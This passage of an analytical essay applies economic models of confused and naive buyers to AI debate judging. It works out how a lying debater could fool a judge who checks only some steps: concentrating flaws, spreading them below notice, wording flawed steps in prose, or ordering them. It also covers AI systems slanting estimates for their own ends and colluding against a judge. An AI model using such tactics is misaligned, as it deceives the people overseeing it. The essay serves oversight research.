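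If d is also her accuracy without any debate, debate raises her accuracy by v*(1 − d). So debate helps most on questions where her first guess is usually wrong, and very little where it is usually right. Experimenters can estimate d by having the judge answer alone, as *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) did in one of its baselines. The estimate is approximate because a debate that the judge can't follow may still change her first guess.

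The judge's leaning also affects whether lying pays. Imagine a debater that can choose its side, with its opponent taking the other one. If the judge tosses a coin when she's confused, the debater wins ½(1 + v*) of the time with the truth and ½(1 − v*) with the falsehood. It should choose the truth however small v* is, so even a judge who is right only 55% of the time gives debaters a reason to be honest. But if d is below

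(½ − v*)/(1 − v*),

the falsehood wins more often. With ten incomparable formats the threshold is about 0.44, so a mild prejudice against the truth is enough. If v* is at least ½, no prejudice is strong enough, because the judge can compare the arguments at least half the time.

That last conclusion depends on the generous assumption that the judge drops her prior completely once she can compare. If she keeps some of it, a strong prejudice could still make lying the better choice. In the experiment on debaters' own beliefs, models given a choice tended to favour the judge's side. The questions were subjective, so the models weren't necessarily choosing falsehoods, but the incentive is the same.

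### When slant pays only if the judge accepts it

Now imagine that a company asks two AI systems how many hours of computing time a project needs. Whichever estimate it accepts, that system gets the hours and can use any surplus for its own purposes. The other gets nothing. The surplus is the slant, measured so that at 1 the company would notice and refuse to pay. Each system's expected payoff is

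slant × probability of winning,

which is exactly what a firm earns in the market model, with slant in place of price. Neither system is the honest one. Each of them chooses its slant as well as its format.

With a coin-toss default, each system earns ½(1 − v*) in a symmetric equilibrium if the comparability structure is weighted-regular. Together, the two payoffs make up the slant of the accepted answer, so the judge accepts an average slant of

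1 − v*.

With 2, 4 and 10 incomparable formats, that is 0.50, 0.75 and 0.90. The judge still picks the less slanted answer 75%, 62.5% and 55% of the time, as often as she found the true one in assigned-side debate. But a judge who is fairly good at choosing between two answers can still end up far from the truth, because both answers are slanted. With two formats, neither system ever gives an answer with a slant below ⅓, and with ten the minimum is about 0.82.

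Measuring a judge's accuracy in assigned-side debate isn't enough to determine how much slant she would accept here. A judge with two incomparable formats and a judge with the star graph at q = 0.5 are both 75% accurate, but the first accepts an average slant of 0.50 and the second accepts 0.67. The second accepts more because the star graph isn't weighted-regular and the systems earn more than their max-min payoffs.

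The market model also assumes that the loser doesn't care which answer the judge accepts. Suppose instead that the two systems want opposite things, so that each one subtracts the other's accepted slant from its own. The game is then zero-sum, although slant still pays. A system that loses the judge by slanting too much now pays for it twice, once by giving up its own slant and once by suffering its rival's. Both therefore slant less. If the formats are mutually incomparable, the average accepted slant falls from 1 − v* to

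[(1 − v*)²/(2v*)] · ln[(1 + v*)/(1 − v*)].

With two formats, that is 0.27 instead of 0.50. With ten, it is 0.81 instead of 0.90, so opposed interests help much less when the judge can rarely compare.

The post *Unexploitable search* also proposes a zero-sum game, for a closely related problem. A coding task or a request for research advice may have many correct solutions, and an AI system rewarded only for correctness can choose among them for its own ends. The game is meant to have an equilibrium in which the system doesn't exploit this freedom. By the calculation above, setting two systems against each other isn't enough to achieve this if the judge often can't tell which answer is more slanted.

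In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) couple the rewards of two agents, so that each one's incentives depend on what the other does. If the agents' unknown biases follow a sufficiently simple known pattern, this can bring both agents' actions close to what the human wants. However, the rewards in their basic framework can depend on the true state of the world, and a judge who can't tell which of two answers is closer to the truth can't assign rewards that depend on it.

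### What a zero-sum reward removes

In the computing-time example, both systems are better off if the company is confused, because their combined payoff equals the slant it accepts. They therefore share an interest in making their answers hard to compare, as firms do when they commit to formats before prices. Assigned-side debate removes that shared interest. The honest debater loses whatever the liar gains from a failed comparison, so the honest debater always works to restore the comparison.

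Even against the honest debater's best strategy, the liar wins ½(1 − v*) of the debates, which is 25% with two incomparable formats and 45% with ten.

A reward for winning also makes the game zero-sum only if winning is all the debaters want. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) warns that advanced debaters might collaborate to deceive the judge. They would have no reason to do so in a strictly zero-sum game, where any gain for one is a loss for the other, so they would need some other goal that deceiving the judge could serve.

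*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) models a debater that has such a goal. Besides its reward for winning, the debater has a second objective, which it pursues by choosing among arguments that would win anyway. In the paper's example, it shades its claims slightly in each round, too little to change the outcome. The shading carries information about something the judge wasn't asked to assess, and the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. In the computing-time example, more slant lowers a system's chance of winning, but this debater can get part of what it wants without lowering its chance, even when the verdict is correct.

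### Making arguments easier to compare

Making simple formats easier to compare can raise prices in the market, but it can't lower the judge's accuracy in assigned-side debate. Suppose training or a new rule raises some comparison probabilities and lowers none. If the honest debater keeps choosing formats as before, its chance of a comparison is at least as high as it was, whatever format the liar chooses, so v* can't fall.

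In the earlier example, with two simple formats and four complex ones, the reforms have quite different effects in the two kinds of debate. The last row shows another reform, which makes simple and complex formats easier to compare with each other.

| | Accuracy in assigned-side debate | Average accepted slant when slant pays |
|---|---|---|
| No reform | 75% | 0.636 |
| Simple formats merged | 75% | 0.667 |
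| Complex formats partly comparable | 75% | 0.575 |
| Simple–complex comparisons succeed 60% of the time instead of 50% | 80% | 0.527 |

Merging the simple formats leads the judge to accept more slant, because the systems switch to complex formats more often, as the firms did in the price-format model. This cannot happen in assigned-side debate, where the liar already always uses complex formats.

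For the same reason, the first two reforms don't improve accuracy either. In this example, the honest debater always uses a simple format and the liar always uses a complex one. Teaching the judge to compare two simple arguments wouldn't help, because she always has to compare a simple argument with a complex one.

Comparisons are guaranteed not to hurt only if they are correct. *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight*, a post about a small experiment, shows that they can hurt when they aren't. AI debaters argued over 106 questions about fictional worlds that the judge knew nothing about. The judge could check a claim by asking another model, which had the full description, whether the text supported it. With no checks, a judge as strong as the debaters picked the false answer in 1.9% of debates. This rose to 8.8% with one check and 9.4% with two, then fell to 5.3% with five. For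 a weaker judge, the rate rose from 18.6% with no checks to 26.1% with two.

Some of these errors came from the checks. In one case, the judge asked whether the text said that a penalty had been paid "without dispute." The text said the penalty had been paid but didn't mention disputes, so the answer was no, which made an essentially true claim look false. In other cases, the judge confirmed a true but irrelevant claim by the liar and then trusted the rest of its argument. The stronger judge's new errors were mostly of the first kind, and the weaker judge's were mostly of the second.

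Such errors are easy to add to the model. If a comparison gives the right answer with probability c, accuracy is πc + (1 − π)d, and more comparisons help only if c is greater than d. The stronger judge was already right 98.1% of the time without checks, so checks would have had to give the right answer more often than that to help. If c is less than d, the debaters swap roles, and the honest one does better by avoiding comparisons.

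### One format that is comparable with every other

In assigned-side debate, Proposition 1 of the market paper implies that the honest debater always wins if it has a format that is comparable with every other, because v* is then 1. Neither the liar's choice of format nor the judge's prior affects the result. When systems benefit from slant, the same condition reduces both systems' slant to zero.

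A format that comes close is also valuable. If the judge can compare it with any other format at least 90% of the time, the honest debater can guarantee 95% accuracy by always using it. In the star graph with q = 0.9, the average accepted slant when slanting is advantageous would be about 0.19. But the condition must hold for every format a liar might use, so a format that is comparable with all the familiar styles of argument gives no guarantee against a new one.

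Debate researchers can avoid this problem by prescribing the format. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) sets out a protocol in which one debater breaks a claim down into sub-claims. If the original claim is correct, that debater can always win by decomposing every claim honestly and correctly. If it is incorrect, the opponent can find a flawed sub-claim to show the judge. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning it is best whatever the other side does. The protocol has the same effect as a universally comparable format, but both debaters have to follow it, whereas firms in a market choose whether to adopt such a format.

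Not every prescribed format works. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, explain that in earlier protocols of this type, a dishonest debater could use little computation to produce a decomposition that its honest opponent could refute only by solving an intractable problem. In the price-format model's terms, the dishonest debater has found a format that the judge can't compare with anything the honest debater can produce. The honest debater can't fix this by copying the format, whereas in the market two prices in the same format are always comparable. The paper's new protocol lets the honest debater win with about as much computation as its opponent uses, but only under certain assumptions about the stability of the argument.

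## What happens when a buyer or a judge checks only one part of the offer?

Unlike the buyer in the price-format model, a buyer who checks only one part of each offer can always rank the offers, but often ranks them wrongly. In Spiegler's 2006 model of such buyers, sellers respond by being generous in some parts of the offer and greedy in others. A judge who checks one step of a long argument gives a dishonest debater a similar incentive.

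### One service per bank

In the model, several banks each offer a very large number of services. Each service creates a surplus of 1. On terms of x, the customer gets x and the bank keeps 1 − x. A bank can set different terms for different services, so its strategy is a distribution that gives, for every x between 0 and 1, the fraction of its services on which the customer gets x or less.

The customer has little idea which services she will need. She looks at one randomly chosen service at each bank and joins the bank with the best terms, choosing at random if there is a tie. After that she pays the bank's full range of fees, so on average she gets the mean of its terms, μ. The bank's expected profit is

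(1 − μ) · (probability that she chooses the bank).

In this model, the service that attracts a customer is only one of many she will use, whereas in ordinary models of shopping around, a buyer who finds a good price gets that price. The model also applies to plumbers whose work varies from visit to visit. A customer who has heard one story about each plumber picks the plumber with the best story, but her own visit may go differently.

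This one-sample rule comes from *Games with Procedurally Rational Players* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 1998), which calls it S(1). In one of the paper's examples, a newcomer to a town tries each route to work once and then always takes the one that went best. She may reject the best route because she tried it on the day of a baseball game. Every player in Osborne and Rubinstein's games follows the rule, whereas in Spiegler's market only the buyers do, and the firms are fully rational. Osborne and Rubinstein show that players who follow the rule may choose an option that is worse than another whatever their opponents do, but they never choose it more often than the better one.

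The rule would make sense if each bank offered the same terms on everything, because checking one service would then reveal the terms of all the others. Spiegler relates the rule to the "law of small numbers", the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman's name for the tendency to expect a small sample to resemble the whole.

A buyer may also use such a rule only when she has to choose. *Buridanic Competition* (Bachi and Spiegler, 2014) models products with two attributes. If neither product beats the other, the buyer keeps her default if she has one, and otherwise decides by one attribute picked at random. Most debate experiments require a verdict, so the judge has no default to keep.

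### Why sellers vary their terms

If every bank had to offer uniform terms, the one-sample rule would work perfectly, and competition would give the whole surplus to the customer. But banks can do better with varied terms, as Spiegler shows with three firms. Suppose firms 1 and 2 both spread their terms evenly between 0 and 1, and firm 3 offers terms of a on everything. It beats each rival with probability a, so it wins the customer with probability a² and earns

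(1 − a) · a².

Firm 3 could instead offer the best possible terms on a fraction a of its services and the worst possible on the rest. The average customer gets just as much as before. But firm 3 now wins whenever she happens to look at one of the generous services, so it earns

(1 − a) · a.

With a = ½, its profit doubles from 0.125 to 0.25. The generous services attract customers, and the other services make money from them. Spiegler compares the generous services to loss leaders, the goods a shop sells very cheaply to bring people in. In this model, loss leaders are a way of confusing customers, even though they may look like a sign of fierce competition.

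The firms in the price-format model randomise so that their rivals can't predict their choices. But a bank would vary its terms even if its rivals knew exactly what it was doing, because it wants to mislead the customer.

### More sellers, the same average

Spiegler's Proposition 1 says that the market has exactly one symmetric equilibrium. With two firms, each spreads its terms evenly from 0 to 1. With three or more, each firm offers the best possible terms on a sizeable fraction of its services and spreads the rest over a range of poor terms. If A is the solution between ½ and 1 (other than 1 itself) of

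Aⁿ − 2A + 1 = 0,

then a fraction 1 − A of the services have terms of 1, and the rest have terms between 0 and (n/2)·Aⁿ⁻¹. For three firms, A is about 0.62.

| Number of firms | Share of services on the best terms | Best terms among the rest | Average terms | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
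| 6 | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Very many | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The customer gets half the surplus however many firms compete for her, and more firms only make the terms more extreme. Spiegler couldn't rule out equilibria in which three or more firms use different strategies, but he proved that no firm's average terms exceed ½ in such equilibria either.

To see why the average stays at ½, consider a bank that offers terms of 1 on a fraction α of its services and 0 on the others. In equilibrium, such a bank attracts nobody with its bad services. If a good one wins the customer with probability h, the bank earns

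(1 − α) · α · h.

Extra rivals make h smaller, but the best choice of α is ½ for any h. Spiegler also shows that in equilibrium a service's chance of winning the customer is proportional to its terms. A bank therefore earns the same from any mixture of the terms in use with the same average, so the average of ½ also holds for the more complicated distributions in the table.

When banks also choose how much to spend on quality, competition can waste money. Spiegler assumes that each extra unit of spending improves a service by less than the one before, so there is an efficient amount to spend. To win customers, a bank may make a service free and also spend more than the efficient amount on improving it. If spending c gives a quality of 2√c, the formula implies that this waste begins when a fifth bank enters the market. The banks' combined profits don't change, so customers bear the entire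 loss.

### When the buyer could have stayed away

So far the customer has had to join a bank. Suppose instead that she can keep an existing arrangement that she knows gives her μ₀, which is more than ½. With three or more banks, each one then offers the best terms on half its services and the worst on the other half, without improving its average terms. Terms worse than μ₀ can't attract her, so the banks might as well make them as bad as possible.

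The buyer leaves her old arrangement if at least one of the services she checks is good. With n banks competing for her, this happens with probability 1 − (½)ⁿ, and when she leaves she gets ½ on average. If her old arrangement gives her 0.8 and three banks compete, she leaves it 87.5% of the time and gets about 0.54 overall. With ten banks, she leaves it 99.9% of the time and gets just over 0.50. She would have been better off staying out of the market. Spiegler calls this market exploitation, and it happens because she gives one service at a new bank the same weight as everything she knows about her old arrangement.

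Looking at more services helps the buyer, but the banks change their offers in response. In the generalised rule, S(K), she looks at K services per bank and picks the bank with the best average. Spiegler didn't find the general equilibrium for this rule, but he found that a bank can guarantee itself some profit by offering the best terms on K/(K + 1) of its services and the worst on the rest. If she looks at nine services, the bank offers the best terms on 90% of them and the worst on 10%. If she also has an outside option worth the full 1, every bank makes this offer. With very many banks, she almost always gives up the outside option for a bank and loses a tenth of the surplus.

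### A judge who checks one step

The results for judges below are new, untested derivations from Spiegler's paper, which isn't about debate. In the debate version, a service is a step in an argument, and its terms are the step's soundness, from 0 (broken) to 1 (flawless). The judge checks one random step of each argument and picks the answer whose step is sounder, tossing a coin if the two steps are equally sound.

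Suppose that in assigned-side debate, the true argument is sound at every step, while the false one can't be and has an average soundness of 0.9. If every step of the false argument has a soundness of 0.9, it loses every time, because whichever step the judge checks is weaker than the honest debater's. If instead 90% of its steps are flawless and 10% are broken, then 90% of the time the judge finds nothing wrong and tosses a coin. As a result, the false argument wins 45% of debates, and the judge's accuracy is only 55%.

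Between these two cases, the liar does better the more it concentrates the weakness. If the flawed steps each fall short by s, there need to be 0.1/s of them to keep the average at 0.9, so the liar wins

½ · (1 − 0.1/s)

of the time. That is 25% for s = 0.2, 40% for s = 0.5 and 45% for s = 1. A small flaw costs the liar as much as a large one if the judge checks that step, so it prefers a few large flaws.

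If the judge checks K steps of each argument and a fraction f of the false argument's steps are broken, she is right with probability

1 − (1 − f)ᴷ/2.

For f = 0.1, this is 1 − 0.9ᴷ/2.

| Steps checked per argument | 30% of steps broken | 10% broken | 1% broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 55% | 50.5% |
| 5 | 92% | 70% | 52% |
| 10 | 99% | 83% | 55% |
| 22 | almost 100% | 95% | 60% |

A judge needs to check 22 steps to reach 95% accuracy when a tenth of the steps are broken, and about 230 when only a hundredth are. A liar who can pack the same falsehood into fewer broken steps, or add sound steps around it, therefore forces the judge to check many more steps, even though each flaw is no harder to recognise.

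The honest debater's mistakes matter too. If a fraction h of its steps are broken, the accuracy of a judge who checks one step per argument is

½ · (1 + f − h).

An honest debater that slips in 3% of its steps therefore loses slightly more often than it wins against a liar with one broken step in a hundred. Such slips may be common on hard problems. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians grade 1,860 steps from 200 solutions that three of the leading AI models of 2025 wrote to olympiad problems. Only 58% of the steps were correct. The graders were strict and also marked down any step that relied on an earlier mistake, and newer models make fewer errors. Even so, an honest argument that is sound at every step is an idealisation.

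When debaters profit from slant, Spiegler's results apply almost unchanged. In the computing-time example, suppose each estimate has hundreds of items and the company checks only one per estimate. The accepted estimate then has an average slant of ½, however many systems compete. With two systems, the padding is spread evenly between zero and the maximum. With three, each system leaves 38% of its items unpadded and pads the rest by at least 0.43.

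### Reading the debate or answering alone

The judge's outside option is to ignore the debate and give her own answer. Suppose she would be right 70% of the time on her own. If a tenth of the liar's steps are broken and she checks one step of each argument, relying on the debate lowers her accuracy to 55%. She would have to check five steps of each argument to do at least as well as she would alone. If she would be right 80% of the time alone, she would have to check nine, and if 90%, sixteen.

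The damage comes from what she does when both steps are sound. The one-sample rule has her toss a coin, although she has learned nothing that should change her mind. If she kept her own answer in those cases, her accuracy would be

1 − (1 − d) · (1 − f)ᴷ,

where d is her accuracy without the debate. With d = 0.7 and one step checked, she would be right 73% of the time, so the debate would help her a little. Reading can leave her worse off only because a sound step persuades her to give up a better-informed opinion, just as one good service persuades Spiegler's customer to leave an arrangement that she knows to be better.

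Some judges do seem to be persuaded by a whole argument after checking only one part of it. In the fictional-worlds experiment, the weaker judge sometimes trusted a liar's whole argument after confirming one irrelevant claim. There is similar evidence from single arguments. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo, 2026) cites a finding by Tu and colleagues that weaker AI judges accept wrong answers more readily when the answers come with a fluent chain of reasoning.

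### Which steps do judges check?

Spiegler says that random sampling is a simplification. If all customers check only a few services they consider important, such as the interest rate on the main account, banks will compete fiercely on those and offer the worst possible terms on anything that nobody checks. If banks can decide which service the customer looks at, for example through advertising, she gets almost nothing.

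AI judges don't appear to choose at random which part of a solution to check. Taşaltı and colleagues audited a measure of mathematical ability that counts a correct answer only if an AI judge also approves the reasoning. They made small automatic edits to 720 correctly answered solutions to problems in English, Turkish and Portuguese. Three judges accepted 93%, 98% and 90% of the unedited solutions, and 93%, 98% and 92% of those with one wrong number in the middle of the reasoning. Removing the last quarter of the reasoning but keeping the correct final answer also hardly changed the rates. When the final answer was wrong, two of the judges became much stricter, but the third still accepted most of the solutions.

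The first result fits the one-sample rule, because a judge who checked a few random steps of a long solution would usually miss one altered number. The second result doesn't fit, because a random sample would miss the final answer just as often as any other step. The two stricter judges evidently gave special weight to the answer and to whether the reasoning agreed with it. They accepted more wrong answers when Taşaltı and colleagues also changed the reasoning to support those answers. In a debate, a competent liar's argument always supports its own answer, so it passes that check, and the liar can most safely put a flaw in the middle of the argument.

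The order of the steps also matters, because people often read several steps in a row and learn less from neighbouring steps than they would from a random selection. *Aggregate Efficiency in Games* (Mudekereza, 2025) studies people who treat related pieces of information as if they were independent. In large populations their errors usually cancel out, but they persist when someone who benefits from them controls what people see. A debater controls the order of its own argument, so it could put ten broken steps next to each other in an argument of 100 steps. A judge who reads five consecutive steps from a random starting point would then see a broken one about 15% of the time, and her accuracy would be 57%. If the five steps were chosen independently, her accuracy would be 70%.

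Limited attention can also protect buyers when high prices attract it. *Competing for Consumer Inattention* (de Clippel, Eliaz and Rozen, 2014) models people who buy several kinds of goods and can look for the best price in only some of the markets. A high price draws attention to its market, so leading firms keep their prices low to avoid scrutiny. Compared with fully attentive buyers, these buyers miss more of the best offers but pay less on average and are better off. If a judge checked whichever claims looked most surprising, a debater would have a similar reason to make its claims more modest, but the judge would still miss a flaw that looked ordinary.

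In a debate, the opponent can also direct the judge's attention. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that a judge can decide even very complex questions by reading a tiny part of the debate if the opponent points to the error, whereas random checks of a long argument would probably miss it.

### Are all steps equally important?

A bank customer can put up with a few bad fees if the others are good, so in Spiegler's model her welfare depends on the average. But a proof with one broken step may be worthless, so Pandit and colleagues count a solution as correct only if all its steps are. By that standard, Claude Sonnet 4, one of the models they tested, wrote four correct solutions out of 72, although more than half of its steps were correct.

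A judge who checks only a sample of steps can miss the error, because a false argument may need only one broken step. If that step is one of 100 and she checks 22 different steps of each argument, she finds it 22% of the time. If she guesses when she finds nothing, her accuracy is 61%. Later steps may not reveal the mistake, because they can follow validly from the false step and look correct when checked in isolation. In Pandit and colleagues' data, errors tend to appear after the first few steps, so a judge who reads only the opening of a solution will often miss them. Their models were trying to solve the problems, though, and a debater trying to deceive the judge might put its flaws elsewhere.

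If an argument leaves out a necessary condition, no sample of its steps can contain the flaw. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), a study of flawed explanations, compares omissions with contradictions and invented facts, and reports that omissions are the hardest of the three for both people and AI models to detect. A model caught 31% of the omissions when told only to look for errors, and 79% when the instruction listed the types of error, with the same rate of false alarms. A judge who asks what an argument should contain can therefore find flaws that she would miss by checking only the steps she is given.

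### Does the judge recognise a broken step?

In the one-sample rule, the judge sees exactly how sound a step is once she checks it. Suppose instead that she recognises a broken step with probability r. Her accuracy is then

1 − (1 − f·r)ᴷ/2,

as long as she never rejects a sound step. If r is ½ and a tenth of the steps are broken, checking five steps per argument makes her right 61% of the time instead of 70%, and checking 22 makes her right 84% of the time instead of 95%.

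For weak judges, r can be much lower. Pandit and colleagues found that the weaker AI models in their test marked nearly every step as correct. Their scores for GPT-4.1 imply that it approved about 98% of the correct steps but caught only about 14% of the incorrect ones. At that rate, accuracy would be at most 63% even with 22 checks per argument. GPT-5's average accuracy over correct and incorrect steps was 87%, compared with 56% for GPT-4.1.

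The wording of a step may affect whether a judge notices a flaw in it. *C2-Faith* (2026) reports that when the AI model o4-mini wrongly accepted an altered step in mathematical reasoning, it tended to write that the step "directly follows" from the previous one, without really testing it. It missed more of the alterations in steps full of procedural words such as "let" and "substitute", and caught more in steps with fractions, roots and sums. A dishonest debater might therefore get a flawed step past this judge more easily by writing it in words instead of mathematical notation.

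Checking every step separately can help a strong judge too. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) reports a test on 21 research-level proofs, ten of them invalid. An AI model that assessed each proof as a whole caught eight of the ten. The two it missed made rigorous-looking but false claims about mathematics relatively unfamiliar to the model. Another procedure went through the proofs step by step, traced any outside results they relied on, and rejected all ten invalid proofs. With so few invalid proofs, the difference is only suggestive.

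If the judge can't see small flaws, the liar's best strategy may be to spread flaws across all the steps instead of concentrating them. Suppose the judge notices a weakness only when a step falls short by more than 0.1. The liar can then make every step fall short by exactly 0.1, and the judge will never find anything wrong, however many steps she checks.

### What if the judge learns?

The customers in Spiegler's model don't learn from experience. He accepts that customers might eventually discover a bank's whole fee structure, but expects them to rely on a partial picture for a long time. In a survey of buyers' mistakes, Michael Grubb also lists limited experience of a market among the reasons markups may not fall as more sellers compete.

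If customers hear more stories about popular banks, they will judge those banks more accurately. Spiegler notes that a bank might then prefer fewer customers, because they would be easier to exploit. *Representative Sampling Equilibrium*, by Danenberg and Spiegler, develops this idea by assuming that people get more observations of an option the more it is used, so their judgments of rarely chosen options are less reliable. By analogy, a judge who gets feedback might become good at assessing the kinds of argument she sees often but remain easy to fool with unusual ones.

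An AI judge learns from its verdicts only if someone retrains it or gives it a record of past debates. Debaters that train against a fixed judge over thousands of debates can find out which steps it checks. Spiegler's assumption that sellers understand the market and buyers don't may therefore fit AI debate better than it fits banking, where customers can learn from their monthly statements.

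## Can a judge be exploited through what she fails to foresee?

A buyer can read every line of an offer, compare it correctly with its rivals and still choose badly because she is wrong about what she will do after signing. In *Bounded Rationality and Industrial Organization* (2011), Spiegler sorts the research on imperfect buyers into three strands. The first concerns a limited ability to anticipate and control future choices, the second a limited ability to understand complex markets, and the third sensitivity to reference points. A buyer who mispredicts her own behavior belongs to the first strand, while buyers who can't compare formats, or who check only one fee out of dozens, belong to the second.

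### The action she imagines and the action she takes

Eliaz and Spiegler (2006), in *Contracting with Diversely Naive Agents*, model one seller and many buyers over two periods. In the first period, a buyer may sign a contract that sets a fee t for each action a she might take in the second. Her tastes change between the periods, so an action worth u(a) to her when she signs is worth v(a) when she acts. The seller knows her tastes will change, but she believes they will stay the same with probability θ. She is fully sophisticated at θ = 0 and fully naive at θ = 1.

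Write a_u for what she would do if her tastes stayed the same, and a_v for what she will do once they have changed. On signing day the contract is worth

θ · [u(a_u) − t(a_u)] + (1 − θ) · [u(a_v) − t(a_v)].

Both terms use u, because she judges her future behaviour by the tastes she has now. Eliaz and Spiegler call a_u the imaginary action and a_v the real one. The seller collects only the fee for the real action, and sets the fee for the imaginary action to get her to sign.

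In the casino example, a visitor wants to play a slot machine once and will pay at most $6. After one game, she will pay up to $5 for each of ten more. The casino offers a standard price of $6 per game and a promotion with the first game free and ten more for $49.99. A naive visitor takes the promotion, expecting to leave after her free game, but then pays $49.99 to play the other ten. A sophisticated visitor pays $6 for one game because she knows she won't be tempted to play more at that price.

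### Fees of 10 and 17

The following example puts simple numbers on their model. A card company has no costs, and a customer who doesn't sign gets 0.

| | Worth to her today | Worth to her later | Fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaying on time | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Carrying a balance | 4 | 12 | 17 |

A naive customer expects to repay. Repaying is worth 10 to her and costs 10, so she has no reason to refuse the contract. By the time the bill arrives, her tastes have changed. Repaying would now leave her with 5 − 10 = −5, and carrying the balance would leave her with 12 − 17 = −5. She is indifferent, so a slightly lower fee for carrying is enough to make her choose it. She then ends up with 4 − 17 = −13 by the tastes she had when she signed. She loses 5 even by her later tastes, but she can no longer get out of the contract.

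The company can't get more than this. If repaying cost more than 10, she wouldn't sign, and if carrying a balance cost more than 7 above that, she would repay. Eliaz and Spiegler give the general ceiling as the largest value of v minus the seller's cost, plus the largest value of u − v, which here is 12 + 5 = 17. A contract is exploitative if the buyer pays more for the real action than she would have agreed to pay for it on signing day. The seller includes such a contract in its menu exactly when the general ceiling is higher than the most it could earn from a fully sophisticated buyer, which here is 10.

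A sophisticated customer foresees that he would carry the balance, so he refuses this contract. The company offers him another with the same fee of 10 for repaying but a fee of, say, 30 for carrying a balance. Under that contract he will repay, so he breaks even and the company earns 10. The naive customer expects to break even under either contract. To make sure she picks the one meant for her, the company can lower its repayment fee by 0.01 and its fee for carrying a balance by 0.02. Her contract now looks better in every respect, but the sophisticated customer still turns it down because he wants the harsh penalty.

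Choosing a contract with higher fees on everything is hard to explain unless the borrower wants the discipline. Eliaz and Spiegler cite a 1971 survey by White and Munger in which 29% of borrowers had deliberately taken a high-interest loan over a low-interest one. We can't tell whether those borrowers wanted the discipline without knowing how they would have repaid the cheaper loan. The evidence for naive borrowers is more direct. Lawrence Ausubel compared two credit card offers that differed only in their introductory terms, 4.9% for six months and 6.9% for nine. More people accepted the first, though most of them would have paid less under the second because they kept borrowing after the six months ended.

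### Buyers who are partly naive

Most people probably suspect they might slip. If the company knows a customer's θ, the best exploitative contract in the example charges 13θ − 3 for repaying and 13θ + 4 for carrying a balance.

| Her belief that her tastes won't change | Fee for repaying | Fee for carrying a balance | Her loss by today's tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.50 | 10.50 | 6.50 |
| 75% | 6.75 | 13.75 | 9.75 |
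| 100% | 10.00 | 17.00 | 13.00 |

The less sure she is of herself, the more the company must offer her for the case in which she turns out to be right. If she thinks her chance of being right is below about 46%, the company does better with the commitment contract.

Usually a company can't see how naive a customer is, so it has to offer a menu and let customers choose. Eliaz and Spiegler prove that the company's most profitable menu splits customers at a cutoff, with everyone below it taking the same commitment contract and everyone above it taking an exploitative one. The company earns more from the more naive customers. If all values of θ are equally common in the example, the cutoff is about 0.73, and the 27% of customers above it sign a contract with fees of 6.50 and 13.50. A fully naive customer then loses 9.50 instead of 13, because the company has lowered its fees to attract slightly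 less naive customers.

The presence of sophisticated customers doesn't help the naive customer. In ordinary price discrimination, a seller has to give its best customers a discount so that they don't switch to the offer designed for others. Here the commitment contract is worth nothing to any customer, so nobody needs a discount to stay away from it. Eliaz and Spiegler also show that the seller never turns sophisticated customers away if it can profit from them.

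The protection that a little self-doubt seems to give in the table depends on what the buyer doubts. Suppose she is certain that carrying a balance will tempt her later, but expects it to be worth 11.9 to her when it will be worth 12. The company charges 10 and 16.95. She expects to prefer repaying by a narrow margin, then prefers carrying the balance by an equally narrow one, and loses 12.95, almost as much as someone who foresaw no temptation. *Exploiting Naivete about Self-Control in the Credit Market* finds the same effect in a fuller model of lending. A borrower who mispredicts her impatience even slightly delays part of her repayment despite the penalty, and also borrows too much because she underestimates what the credit will cost. The paper proposes forbidding penalties that jump at a threshold, for instance by requiring a linear price.

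### A bet on her own behaviour

*Behavioral Contract Theory*, a review of the field, uses the term "exploitative contracting" for contracts designed mainly to take advantage of people's mistakes. Eliaz and Spiegler describe what happens in them as speculation, since each side signs in the belief that it is getting the better of the other. The size of the bet is

[u(a_u) − v(a_u)] + [v(a_v) − u(a_v)],

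which in the example is (10 − 5) + (12 − 4) = 13. The customer forecasts that she will come out at 0, the company forecasts that she will come out at −13, and the company is right.

Two people who disagree about a fact, and are both certain, would like to bet without limit. Here, no court can observe the customer's tastes, so the contract can refer only to what she does. She can always win the bet by repaying, so the company can't raise the stakes beyond the point at which she would repay.

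In the model, the buyer's tastes change and she also forecasts them wrongly. Eliaz and Spiegler consider each feature separately, which shows that the wrong forecast makes the bet possible. If her tastes may change but she and the seller agree on the odds, the seller offers a single contract and exploits nobody. If she forecasts her tastes wrongly but accepts her later tastes as the measure of her welfare, the seller can still exploit her. In the example, a customer who turns out to value the balance at 12 and pays 17 for it loses 5 instead of 13.

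*Consumer optimism and price discrimination* (Eliaz and Spiegler, 2008) studies such forecasts. Its consumers are optimistic, meaning they give too much weight to situations in which trading with the seller would be very valuable. The seller can't see how optimistic each consumer is, and again uses a menu of tariffs to find out. The paper's working version calls some of these contracts "speculative" because they involve betting on the consumer's future action.

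### Why a rival may keep quiet

All this concerns a single seller. Gabaix and Laibson's *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (2006) explains why a competitor may not warn the customer, even though one would expect it to do so to win her over.

Their example is a hotel room that costs Hilton $100 to provide. Guests don't think about extras such as parking and the telephone when they book, but later spend $20 on them. For simplicity, the extras cost Hilton nothing. Competition pushes the room price down to $80, so Hilton just breaks even. A rival called Transparent charges $100 for the room, includes the extras for free, and advertises what Hilton charges for them. A guest who learns about Hilton's charges can avoid them by taking a taxi or using her own phone, an inconvenience worth $10 to her. Including that inconvenience, Hilton now costs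 her $90 and Transparent costs her $100, so she stays with Hilton. The advertisement has helped her and hurt Hilton, but Transparent has gained nothing.

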